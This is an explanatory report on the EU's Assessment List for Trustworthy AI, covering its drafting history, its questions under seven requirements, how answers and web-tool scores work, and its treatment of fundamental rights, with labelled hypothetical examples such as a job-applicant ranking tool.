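# What the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI Asks Developers to Document

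## What is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, and where did it come from?

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a checklist for organisations to examine the artificial intelligence (AI) products they build, buy or use. Its questions fall under seven headings and cover how accurately and safely a product works, as well as its effects on people's rights, society and the environment. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 advisers appointed by the European Commission (the EU's executive) in 2018, wrote the list and presented the final version on 17 July 2020. Anyone can download it from the Commission's page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. Using the list is voluntary, and organisations answer the questions about their own products without an inspector checking the answers.

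### The expert group

The European Commission invited applications for the group in March 2018, a month before it published its AI strategy. In the call, it planned for up to 30 members. It received nearly 500 applications and chose 52 people from academia, business and civil society, as it announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Google, IBM, Bosch and BMW were among the companies represented, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. Consumer organisations and trade unions also had places.

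Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives a detailed account of the group's work. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission, and the account is sympathetic but frank about the difficulties. The group had to write two documents: ethics guidelines for people who work with AI, and policy recommendations for governments and the EU institutions. Neither would bind the Commission. The members had to adopt their texts by consensus if possible, so companies and unions could not outvote each other. This also gave industry a say in guidance that it would not have to follow. Smuha defends the arrangement on the grounds that companies would have to put the guidelines into practice.

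The members all endorsed the whole text but disagreed about parts of it. They argued until the last hour of their last meeting about whether the risks should include artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can. Smuha recalls that on the most contested points, members often did not divide into industry and civil society camps. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did.

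### What the group meant by trustworthy

The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. Under the Guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful means that it complies with applicable laws, and ethical means that it respects ethical principles and values, including where the law is out of date or doesn't cover an issue. It must be robust both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when the people behind it mean well.

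The December 2018 draft had two components. The first combined law, fundamental rights and ethics, and the second covered technical robustness. Several commenters complained that this blurred the difference between legal requirements and ethical recommendations and, at worst, invited "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group asked a small legal task force to review the text, and lawful and ethical became separate components.

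Although the group made lawfulness a condition of trustworthiness, it offered no guidance on how to achieve it. The Guidelines assume that organisations already obey the law, and they cover only the other two components. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* warns that neither the Guidelines nor the assessment list provides legal advice or creates legal rights or duties towards third parties. A company that completes every item therefore still needs to address legal compliance separately.

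The Guidelines run from the abstract to the concrete. The first chapter sets out four principles, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how and why a system reached its result). The second chapter turns these principles into seven requirements, and ALTAI's items still stand under the same seven headings. The glosses here follow the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019):

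1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and humans supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and access to them.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
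5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, disabled people can use it, and the people it affects have a part in its development.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system is sustainable, and its makers have considered its effects on society and on other living beings.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

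The seven requirements overlap. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course, organised around the requirements, for engineers, research ethics reviewers and others. Participants in the early sessions had trouble deciding which requirement a given problem fell under. In one of the paper's examples, a worry about automated reporting in healthcare might belong under human agency or technical robustness, depending on the system, its setting and the judgement of the person classifying it.

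### The pilot of 2019

The third chapter of the Guidelines contained the pilot list, a first attempt to turn the seven requirements into questions that a working team could answer. The group had doubts about publishing it because, while the first two chapters had gone through long discussion and public comment, nobody had tried the questions on a real product. The original plan was to test them in a few cases before publication, but the Commission's nine-month deadline for the Guidelines ruled this out. The group instead proposed a public trial, which, according to Smuha, gave it more time.

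The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and organisations could give feedback in three ways. The first was an online survey for those who registered. DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* describes two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents. The second was in-depth interviews with selected companies. DataEthics.eu, whose co-founder Gry Hasselbalch was a member of the expert group, reports that there were fifty. The third was the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission had opened to everyone in June 2018, where participants could post comments and examples of good practice.

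More than 350 stakeholders took part, by the Commission's count. Survey respondents had signed up, and the organisations interviewed had answered a call for interest. Because participation was voluntary, the feedback probably came mostly from organisations that already cared about the subject or had staff to spare, and less from small firms with neither the interest nor the staff.

The group summarised the results on the website of its online tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. According to the feedback, the list needed work on its feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and good practice. In response, the group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, and rewrote the rest in plainer, more consistent language, with fewer adjectives that readers could interpret differently. It added "logic jumps" between questions, presumably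 so that a team can skip those that earlier answers make irrelevant. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, a distinction that had caused trouble in the draft Guidelines.

These changes address the complaints about structure and existing rules fairly directly, and shortening the list makes it more feasible. The effect of feedback on content is harder to trace, because none of the nine changes in the group's summary adds or removes a subject.

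The group had agreed on principles and requirements for every AI system, but it thought a one-size-fits-all approach was wrong for putting them into practice. Smuha expected the pilot to lead to a "more tailored" list, and the European Commission reported that the feedback had shown where the list still needed tailoring. The 2020 version was again a single list for all sectors, with the tailoring left to the organisations that use it.

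### The list of 2020

ALTAI exists in two forms, a PDF document and a prototype web tool. The group's vice-chair built the tool with a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics, part of University College Cork in Ireland, to demonstrate what such a list could do, according to AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tool*. A user opens an account, answers the questions, and can save and edit the answers. The tool then produces a chart of the organisation's own ratings and a set of recommendations.

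Only the user sees these results, so a completed ALTAI is an internal document unless the organisation chooses to publish it. Customers and regulators do not automatically see it. *How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's instructions for the tool, also states that the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, and that it accepts no liability for anyone's reliance on the list.

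Organisations can adapt the list by choosing the items relevant to their system and sector, leaving out the others, and adding their own questions. This makes sense for a list that has to serve a hospital as well as a music-streaming service. It also means that two companies can both truthfully report using ALTAI after answering rather different sets of questions.

The Commission describes the list's intended users as developers and deployers of AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI defines the scope slightly more broadly, covering systems that an organisation is developing, deploying, procuring or using. The group recommends that a team from inside or outside the organisation complete the list, with designers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system.

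### Models, systems and who is responsible for them

That recommended team suits a company that knows where its product will be used. Many AI developers do not know this, and much of the later disagreement about ALTAI is about which questions they can be expected to answer.

A customer of an electricity supplier types a question about a bill into a chat window on the supplier's website. The *AI model* is the trained component that turns an input (the customer's question) into an output (the wording of a reply). The *AI system* is the whole product, including the model, the chat window, the connection to the billing records, any filter on what the chatbot may write, and the procedure for passing difficult cases to a human. The *model developer* is the firm that trained the model, and it may sell access to thousands of other businesses. The *system developer* is the software company that built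 the chatbot around the model. The *deployer* is the electricity supplier, not the customer, because the supplier uses the chatbot in its own work.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trained the model GPT-3.5 and also built ChatGPT, the system through which most people used it. When different companies hold the roles, each knows different things about the system. The firm that trained the electricity supplier's model can report its test scores, but may not know whether a customer who gets a wrong answer can reach a human being.

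The AI Act, the EU's binding law of 2024, contains much the same distinctions. Under *Recital 97*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model counts as a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, the "provider" of a system is usually the system developer, and "deployer" means the same as it does here.

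Other sources use these terms more loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers, laws and technical standards and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model. Many were vague about where a model ends and a system begins. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and that the system is the model plus other components, such as an interface. This distinction can determine who is held responsible for harm. They cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the parts they had added had elicited the material.

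The expert group wrote for whole AI systems. In a passage of the Guidelines that Smuha quotes, the group explains that trust depends on a system "in its overall context" and on everyone involved in it, not just on its components. The group also used "develop" broadly, to include research, design and the supply of data. The term covers both the firm that trained the electricity supplier's model and the firm that built the chatbot, although the two could answer quite different questions about it.

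Documentation is the written record that people who did not build a model or system can use to learn what it is for, how well it works and what its makers checked. Its readers include auditors, regulators, deployers who need instructions for use, and system developers considering building on someone else's model.

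## What does the list ask, requirement by requirement?

ALTAI has 69 main questions in 19 subsections, and many of them have follow-up questions. The items have no identifiers. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, numbered them so they could apply the list to a car's pedestrian-braking system, and the total of 69 comes from their numbering. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also had to invent codes for the list's criteria. Two companies that want to compare their answers would first need to agree on a numbering.

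They would also need to agree on what they are assessing. A self-driving car has separate AI components for finding its position, understanding the scene, planning a path, controlling the vehicle and dealing with the people inside. Fernández Llorca and Gómez considered assessing each component separately, but treated the whole vehicle as the system because some criteria make sense only at that level. ALTAI leaves this choice to the organisation.

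The list recommends a preliminary study, with questions about fundamental rights, before the seven requirements. Most of the items quoted below appear in Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review that reprints three items from each requirement.

### Human agency and oversight

The six questions on *human agency and autonomy* cover how the system affects its users. The first ones ask whether it interacts with people, guides them, or takes decisions that affect them. Later ones ask whether users might rely on it too much, whether it could interfere with their decisions in unintended ways, and whether they might form an unhealthy attachment to it. An organisation answers most of these by pointing to the system's design. For example, Borg and colleagues suggest countering over-reliance with a dashboard light that shows the driver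 whether the braking system can work in the present conditions.

*Human oversight* has five questions on who supervises the system and how they can intervene. The expert group distinguishes a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision, from a human on the loop, who intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command has wider control, including the power to switch the system off. One item reads "Did you ensure a 'Stop' button or procedure to safely abort an operation". Other questions cover training for the supervisors and extra controls for systems that learn by themselves.

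How people can oversee a system depends on how fast it acts. The pedestrian-braking system intervenes when a collision is less than four seconds away, so nobody can approve each decision. Borg and colleagues therefore emphasize training the engineers and, in versions of the system that store their data, studying its mistakes afterwards.

### Technical robustness and safety

This is the longest requirement, with 21 questions, and the one closest to what engineers already do.

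*Resilience to attack and security* has six questions. They cover possible attacks and their consequences, cybersecurity certification, and how long the organisation will supply security updates. Some of the attacks are specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs training data from the finished model. Another question is "Did you red-team and/or pen-test the system?", meaning whether people have attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses.

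The five questions on *general safety* are about managing safety over time. One is whether the developer has defined the "risks, risk metrics, and risk levels of the AI system" for each use. Another is about fault tolerance, such as a duplicate system that takes over when the main one fails. The organisation should also have a way to decide when a change to the system calls for a new safety review. This is difficult because, under the engineers' rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything", cited by Borg and colleagues, retraining a neural network on a few extra images can alter its behaviour on all the others.

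The five questions on *accuracy* begin with the damage that low accuracy could do. They then cover whether the data are up to date, complete and representative of the place where the system will work, and whether the organisation has "a series of steps to monitor, and document the AI system's accuracy". Another question is whether the system's operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. This can happen to a recruitment tool if applicants learn which phrases score well and put them in their CVs.

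A single accuracy figure is rarely enough to answer these questions. For the braking system, Borg and colleagues judge that braking for a nonexistent pedestrian is worse than failing to detect a real one, because the driver can still brake for a real pedestrian but can't prevent a sudden stop on a motorway. A developer who reports only the share of correct detections doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

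*Reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility* also has five questions. Reproducibility means the system gives the same result under the same conditions. The questions ask for "a well-defined process" to check that the system meets its goals, a tested plan for when it fails, and a procedure for results in which it has low confidence. The braking system has a component that compares each camera image with the training data. If the image is too unfamiliar, the component rejects it and prompts the driver to take over.

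### Privacy and data governance

*Privacy* has only two main questions, one about the system's effect on privacy and data protection and one about whether people can report problems. The second begins "Did you establish mechanisms that allow flagging issues related to privacy". A working reporting channel, with someone who reads the reports, would satisfy it.

*Data governance* adds four questions about the data. The organisation has to know whether it used personal data and which measures it has put in place under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It should also consider the privacy implications of non-personal data and align its practices with recognised standards for managing data. Borg and colleagues point out that clothing and buildings in street images can reveal religious or political affiliation, so a team that has blurred every face may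 still have privacy implications to report.

### Transparency

Transparency has the fewest main questions of any requirement, with five, but the one on traceability has five follow-ups. They cover the quality of the input data, the data and the model behind a given decision, the quality of the output, and logging. Answering yes to "Can you trace back which data was used by the AI system" requires record-keeping that was in place before the decision.

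Prégent and Grinbaum use audit logs as an example of a tension between requirements, since the logs strengthen accountability but create privacy risks. A company that logs every camera image to answer the traceability question has more to explain in its privacy answers. Because ALTAI puts these questions under separate headings, a company can easily answer both well without noticing the conflict.

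*Explainability* has two questions. The first is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" and the second is whether the organisation asks users if they understood. *Communication* also has two. The first is whether people know they are dealing with a machine, which a chatbot can address by saying it is a chatbot. The second is whether they have learned the system's purpose and limits.

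### Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness

The first of the five questions on *avoidance of unfair bias* asks for a strategy or procedures to avoid bias in the data and the algorithm. Others ask whether the data represent the range of people who will use the system or be subject to it, whether its designers and developers have learned about bias, and whether anyone can report bias.

The last one concerns the organisation's definition of fairness. Borg and colleagues complain that ALTAI requires a definition without suggesting any. The choice can determine whether a tool counts as fair. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 40 in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified people selects 40% of one group and 20% of the other. A tool that shortlists 30 from each group has equal selection rates but passes over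 at least ten qualified people in the first group and includes at least ten unqualified people from the second. Each tool is fair by one common definition and unfair by another. A team can answer with either definition, and whether its later test results look good will depend on which it chose.

*Accessibility and universal design* has four questions about whether people with different abilities can use the system. *Stakeholder participation* has one question about whether the people affected by the system took part in its design and development.

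### Societal and environmental well-being

Most of ALTAI asks what the organisation did, but the main questions under this requirement are about what the system might do to the world. They include whether it could harm the environment, whether it changes people's jobs or the way those jobs are organised, and whether it could have "a negative impact on society at large or democracy". Follow-up questions cover what the organisation has done about these effects. *Environmental well-being* has two main questions, *impact on work and skills* has five, and *impact on society at large or democracy* has one.

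A developer can measure the electricity that training consumed, but the other answers are forecasts and may differ between versions of one product. Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect no harm to jobs from cars that still need a driver ready to take over, but probable job losses from cars that don't. They add that estimates of the wider social and environmental effects of self-driving cars rest on uncertain assumptions.

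### Accountability

*Auditability* has two questions. One of them, "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?", involves more than engineering, since auditors may need material that a company regards as a trade secret. Fernández Llorca and Gómez call this a major challenge for self-driving cars.

The six questions under *Risk management* cover outside guidance or auditing, training, an ethics review board, risk reports from outsiders, and redress for people the system harms. One asks whether the organisation has a process to keep monitoring the system's adherence to ALTAI itself, so the expert group evidently meant the list to be used more than once.

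The expert group removed overlapping questions after the pilot, but Borg and colleagues found that most accountability questions still repeated earlier ones on safety or transparency. The list therefore covers fewer than 69 separate subjects.

### How much of the list is about testing?

The table sorts the 19 subsections by the main type of evidence needed to answer their questions. The grouping is original to this report. The question counts follow Borg and colleagues' numbering and exclude follow-up questions.

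| Evidence an answer mainly needs | Subsections | Number of subsections | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of the model or system | Resilience to attack and security; accuracy; reliability, fallback plans and reproducibility | 3 | 16 |
| A fact about the data | Data governance; traceability | 2 | 5 |
| A feature of the product | Human agency and autonomy; explainability; communication; accessibility and universal design | 4 | 14 |
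| A procedure in the organisation | Human oversight; general safety; privacy; avoidance of unfair bias; stakeholder participation; auditability; risk management | 7 | 26 |
| A judgement about society or the environment | Environmental well-being; impact on work and skills; impact on society at large or democracy | 3 | 8 |

Three of the 19 subsections, which contain 16 of the 69 questions (23%), depend mainly on tests. Procedures account for 26 questions (38%), more than any other kind of evidence.

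Several subsections could fit in a different category. Avoidance of unfair bias is under procedures because it asks for a strategy, training, a reporting channel and a definition, but a team also needs to test for bias to answer it properly. Moving it to testing would raise that category's share to 21 of the main questions, or 30%. Also moving general safety, another borderline case, would raise it to 26, or 38%. More than three-fifths of the main questions would still depend mainly on something other than tests.

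The count of 16 is also too high, because the accuracy questions include one about data quality and one about what the organisation tells users, neither of which is about testing. Security testing covers the whole system, including its connections and access controls, so testing the model alone would answer even fewer questions.

Prégent and Grinbaum use a different classification. Their training course includes a catalogue of practical measures, grouped under ALTAI's requirements and labelled "technical", "organisational" or "both". Technical measures concern design, and organisational ones concern the provider's policies and structures. The label "both" covers measures such as dealing with manipulative behaviour by a system, which may require changing the design as well as restricting use. Human oversight is similarly hard to classify in the table above, because a stop button is a product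 feature but only protects people if a trained person has the authority to press it.

The large share of questions about procedures fits the list's stated purpose. The High-Level Expert Group on AI says ALTAI is meant to help an organisation see whether it already has suitable "solutions or processes" or still needs to create them. But a good process can still produce a poor product, and a team could answer many of these 26 questions well without having shown that its system treats people fairly.

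### What counts as an answer?

Most items take the form "Did you...?" Of the 21 that Radclyffe and colleagues reprint, 15 begin with those words. The other six include the three on societal and environmental well-being.

The evidence needed to support a yes depends on the question's verb. Questions that begin "Did you ensure" or "Did you establish" concern something that should now exist and that a colleague could inspect. Those that begin "Did you consider" concern only whether people thought about a subject. One item reads "Did you consider establishing an AI ethics review board", and a company that briefly discussed the idea and rejected it can truthfully answer yes. The variety may be deliberate, since the expert group says it wanted the questions to balance awareness, assessment, insight and guidance. But it means that a count of yes answers combines measures put in place with ideas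 that were only considered.

ALTAI does not prescribe any document. The European Commission describes the list as "a set of concrete steps for self-assessment", but a team can work through the steps without producing a test report, a data sheet or minutes. Some items, such as the one on documenting accuracy, imply that records exist but do not specify their form. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore built on eleven governance principles, is stricter. Each item on its checklist has a desired outcome, the steps that lead to it, and the documentary evidence or measurements that would confirm the steps.

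Someone who reads a yes with no explanation a year later can't tell whether the team tested the system for a month or just ticked the box. Prégent and Grinbaum describe a related criticism of ethics checklists in general, that people come to believe they have met a requirement because they have completed its questions. In their training sessions, they try to prevent this by having participants debate the questions in groups.

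For an answer to persuade anyone outside the room, it needs at least four things:

- the answer itself, in a sentence or two;
- the evidence, or a note of where to find it;
- the name or role of the person responsible;
- the date, with the version of the system.

The date matters because AI systems change, and a test from March may reveal little about a model that the developer retrained in June. Naming the person responsible matters because many answers describe a continuing activity, such as reading reports of bias, which stops if nobody is assigned to it. ALTAI's items have no identifiers, so a careful record would also include the wording of the question.

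### Three items for a tool that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical software company sells employers a recruitment tool that scores each job application from 0 to 100 and lists the highest first. Recruiters then decide whom to interview. The company is the system developer and the employers are the deployers. The company's records for three items might look like this, with every detail invented.

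| Item, shortened | Answer | Evidence | Responsible | Date and version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to monitor and document accuracy | Partly. The company compares the tool's ranking with recruiters' own rankings every three months. | Report on 2,000 applications that two recruiters ranked independently | Head of data science | 3 March 2026, version 4.1 |
| A "stop" button or procedure | Yes. An employer can switch off the ranking and see applications in order of arrival. | Record of a trial with two employers; instructions for administrators | Product manager | 17 March 2026, version 4.1 |
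| Impact on human work | Yes. Recruiters read fewer applications in full. | Interviews with 12 recruiters at three employers | Head of customer support | 30 March 2026, version 4.0 |

The accuracy item calls for a test, but the company first has to decide what an accurate ranking is. It has chosen agreement with recruiters, so the tool will score well if it repeats the recruiters' mistakes. The company could instead check whether high-ranking applicants turned out to be good at the job, but employers only learn this about the people they hire. "Partly" is an honest answer here, and a reader can learn from the evidence what it means.

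The trial shows that the stop button works, but not what happens to applicants whom the tool ranked low before somebody noticed a fault. If recruiters have already rejected them, turning off the ranking doesn't help them. The item allows for a "procedure" as well as a button, and for this tool the procedure probably matters more. Somebody at the employer, not the software company, has to find the affected applications and read them again.

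The yes on work means only that the system has an effect, which could be good or bad. The recruiters may be glad to read fewer applications, or they may lose the skill of judging them. Twelve interviews can reveal both possibilities but not how common either one is. The interviews also concern version 4.0, while the other two answers concern version 4.1. If the new version changed what recruiters see on the screen, the company should interview them again.

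### How does the web tool turn answers into scores?

In the web tool, some questions offer options and others leave space for text. According to the instructions by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, questions on a white background are for describing the system, and answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations the user receives at the end. Red text is where the organisation is invited to rate its own compliance with a requirement.

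The results appear on a radar chart, also called a spider diagram. It has seven axes, one for each requirement, and a line joins the organisation's scores, so a low score shows up as a dent.

The colour code suggests that the scores come from answers to the red text and the recommendations from answers to the blue questions. If so, a team could receive several recommendations after giving itself full marks, or none after giving itself a low score.

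Radclyffe and colleagues report that the tool does not show users how much each question contributes to the scores or how it treats written answers. The weighting can make a large difference. Suppose the recruitment company rates itself from 1 to 5 on the subsections of societal and environmental well-being, and gives itself 5 for the environment, 1 for work and skills, and 5 for society at large. If each subsection counts equally, the score is 11 divided by 3, or 3.67. If each of the eight main questions counts equally, the same ratings give 2.5, because five of the questions are about work. A score of 3.67 looks respectable, but the company would probably discuss a 2.5.

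*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) applies the list to AgeX, a system that helps dental experts estimate a person's age from an X-ray of the jaws. AgeX's lowest scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. These may be simple averages of whole-number ratings, since three ratings totaling 11 average about 3.67 and four totaling 15 average 3.75, but other calculations could give the same results.

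AgeX also shows how much interpretation a score needs. In response to the low score for human agency, the paper says that the system makes no decisions and leaves them to the dental experts, which many people would count in its favour. The score may be low because some of the questions hardly apply to such a system, or because its developers did less than they could have, and the score alone doesn't show which. For the environment, the paper draws practical conclusions, such as assessing the system's effects continually and reducing its footprint. It concludes that the other five requirements call for no changes.

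Radclyffe and colleagues nevertheless count the scoring among the tool's strengths, because it shows that a governance review can produce a number. They call the tool "objective", which seems too strong because the scores rest on a team's opinion of its own work and an undisclosed formula. The scores may still help a team compare its results across requirements or from one year to the next, provided that the same people apply the same standards.

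The scores are much less reliable for comparing different products. Radclyffe and colleagues object that the tool ignores risk, so a system that allocates seats on an aeroplane is scored on the same scale as one that helps to fly it. The tool also does not adjust for a company's size or experience. A start-up with a small experimental product may deserve a low score without having done anything wrong, and Radclyffe and colleagues expect such firms to be reluctant to publish their charts.

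## What does it ask about fundamental rights?

Fundamental rights are basic legal protections that everyone has, such as the right to privacy or to a fair trial. The EU lists them in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, as well as member states when they apply EU law. The Insight Centre's *Fundamental Rights*, a page of the web tool, describes the preliminary study that ALTAI recommends as a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before anyone uses a system, this assessment examines how it could affect people's rights.

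ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, traces fundamental rights impact assessments to two older practices. Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, companies should look for ways their products and operations may harm people. Under the GDPR, organisations must study risky uses of personal data in a data protection impact assessment. Governments also commonly assess how a new law would affect rights, but Radclyffe and colleagues point out that private companies rarely do anything similar. ALTAI therefore starts with a task that is unfamiliar to many of its users, and includes eleven sample questions to help them.

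### The sample questions

The questions fall into four groups, each with one main question. The main question on discrimination is whether the system could disadvantage people because of their sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or another characteristic listed in Article 21 of the Charter. Two follow-up questions cover whether the organisation has processes to "test and monitor" for discrimination during development, deployment and use, and to correct it.

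The main question about children is whether the system respects their rights, for example by taking the child's best interests into account. The two follow-ups are the same as for discrimination, but concern harm to children. A company can't skip these questions just because it designed its product for adults, since a system that decides on a family's housing also affects the children.

The main question in the privacy group is whether the system protects privacy and personal data in line with the GDPR. One follow-up is whether the organisation has a process for deciding if it needs a data protection impact assessment and if its use of the data is necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Proportionality does not appear in any other group. The second follow-up is about safeguards.

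The only follow-up question on expression and assembly is whether the system could limit a person's freedom to express an opinion openly, take part in a peaceful demonstration or join a union. Unlike the other groups, this one has no question about testing for harm or correcting it. Testing is difficult because, for example, the system's data doesn't show who stayed away from a demonstration because they expected cameras with face recognition. But harm can often be corrected. A social media company can restore lawful posts that its filter deleted, and the list could have asked whether it has a way to do so.

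A team also has to read the questions carefully, because yes is a good answer to some and a bad answer to others. A yes to the main question on discrimination means that the system may discriminate, while a yes to the main question on children means that it respects their rights.

### Which rights are missing?

The first fifty of the Charter's 54 articles contain rights or principles, and the last four explain how to apply them. ALTAI's sample questions mainly concern six of the fifty: private life, personal data, expression, assembly and association, non-discrimination, and the rights of the child. A generous count would reach nine by adding the articles on equality between women and men, older people and disabled people, because sex, age and disability are among the listed characteristics.

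All nine come from the Charter's chapters on freedoms and equality. The sample questions contain nothing from the chapters on dignity, solidarity, citizens' rights or justice, although the page's introduction mentions human dignity. The missing rights include health care, social assistance, fair working conditions and an effective remedy before a court. The questions also leave out some rights from the freedoms chapter, such as education and asylum.

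These gaps matter most in public services. Suppose a city uses an AI system to choose which benefit claims its staff investigate for fraud. If the system wrongly flags a claim and the city stops the payments, the claimant may lose social assistance and need to go to court to get it back. If the case becomes criminal, the presumption of innocence also applies. A team that answered only the sample questions would examine discrimination and privacy, which are relevant, but could miss the rights to social assistance, access to a court and the presumption of innocence.

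The questions are only examples of what an assessment "could include". Some later items in ALTAI touch on rights missing from these questions, including those on working conditions, the environment and redress. But a team with little experience of human rights law will probably treat the examples as the whole task.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) shows how far an assessment can extend beyond the examples. It advises EU-funded researchers and is not official EU guidance. One of its cases is a companion robot that teaches children. Because the robot conveys values as it talks to them, it may affect the right to education, the rights of the child, freedom of thought and religion, and cultural and linguistic diversity. ALTAI's question about children would alert the makers to part of this, but it emphasizes protection from harm, so they might not ask whose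 values the robot teaches.

Fifty articles would be far too many to study in depth for every product. *HH4AI* (Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by filtering. The team assessing a system first describes it, then goes through a checklist of human rights, and assesses in depth only the risks that remain relevant. The paper illustrates the method with a fictional service that decides how urgently patients need care. Starting from a broad list and crossing out what doesn't apply seems safer than starting from four groups of rights and relying on the team to think of the others.

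### Why do rights not count towards the score?

The 2019 Guidelines cover fundamental rights under the first requirement, human agency and oversight. The pilot list asked whether the organisation had carried out an impact assessment if its system could harm those rights, and whether it had documented trade-offs between rights and principles. In the 2020 version, the expert group moved the assessment out of the seven requirements and placed it before the list.

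This made the assessment more prominent and removed the condition that somebody must first suspect harm. The sample questions also give teams more guidance than the pilot list did. But the web tool scores only the seven requirements, so rights were no longer in the part of the list that produces results.

Radclyffe and colleagues call this an "urgent oversight". A company's radar chart will look the same whether it skips the assessment or does one and finds that its product violates people's rights. They argue that the consequences of failing would be serious enough that the score should reflect them. They also think the tool should have included the assessment, since the tool was meant to make trustworthy AI easier for industry.

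They are right that a failed assessment should have some consequence, but a score is a poor way to provide it because scores usually involve averages. Suppose the tool had an eighth axis for fundamental rights, and a company gave itself 1 out of 5 for discrimination and 5 for each of the other three groups of questions. If the groups counted equally, the company would score 4 out of 5 with a product that discriminates, even though good privacy protection doesn't help the people the product treats unfairly.

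Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, rejects a composite score and rates each right separately. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the 2026 advice for researchers likewise uses four levels for likelihood and severity, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. There is also a legal reason to keep rights separate, because the expert group made lawfulness a condition of trustworthy AI, and an organisation can't make up for breaking the law by doing well on transparency.

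Other researchers do use numbers. MediaLaws (2025) describes FRIAct, a method that scores severity and probability for each right in the Charter. Each right keeps its own score, so a serious problem with one stays visible. But the numbers are less exact than they look. In MediaLaws' *Pre-deployment Questionnaire* for FRIAct, a team that plans to test its system's performance may choose any risk level from 1 to 10, so two teams with the same test plan could give very different answers.

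Some answers also suspend the questionnaire, which would address Radclyffe and colleagues' objection better than a score would. The team can't continue if nobody has analysed the input data for bias, if people can't override the system's decisions, or if there is no way to interrupt its operation. Under a similar rule, ALTAI's web tool could have withheld its chart until the organisation had recorded the result of its rights assessment and dealt with any serious problem. A failure would then have a consequence, and good results elsewhere couldn't offset it.

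### What does a full assessment add?

ALTAI's sample questions help a team notice that a right may be at stake, but not decide how serious the risk is or whether the team's response is good enough. Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed one of the more detailed methods for making those decisions.

Mantelero divides likelihood into *probability*, which is how likely the harm is to occur, and *exposure*, which is how much of the affected group it could reach. Severity consists of *gravity*, which is how serious the harm would be, and *effort*, which is how hard it would be for people to overcome it. For each right at stake, the team rates all four, combines them into a single rating, and then considers how to respond.

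The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT, 2025) developed the method into a model for organisations, with a template and four use cases. The Croatian edition, *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), has contributors from universities, a bank and a city council. According to APDCAT's *Model RIA*, the cases were real. Four cases are enough to show that organisations can follow the method, but not that different teams would reach the same ratings. In October 2026 the authority also released free software that rates four risk indicators for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

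In another invented example, a city council wants to use the recruitment tool from the previous section to rank job applicants. The council is the deployer, and here it examines the right to non-discrimination on the ground of sex.

**Who could the system affect?** The council receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men a year. It worries about applicants who have taken long career breaks, because many more women than men take long parental leave. Among the previous year's applicants, 200 women and 40 men had been away from work for more than a year. A tool that marks down career breaks would therefore disadvantage women more often, even if it didn't use sex as an input.

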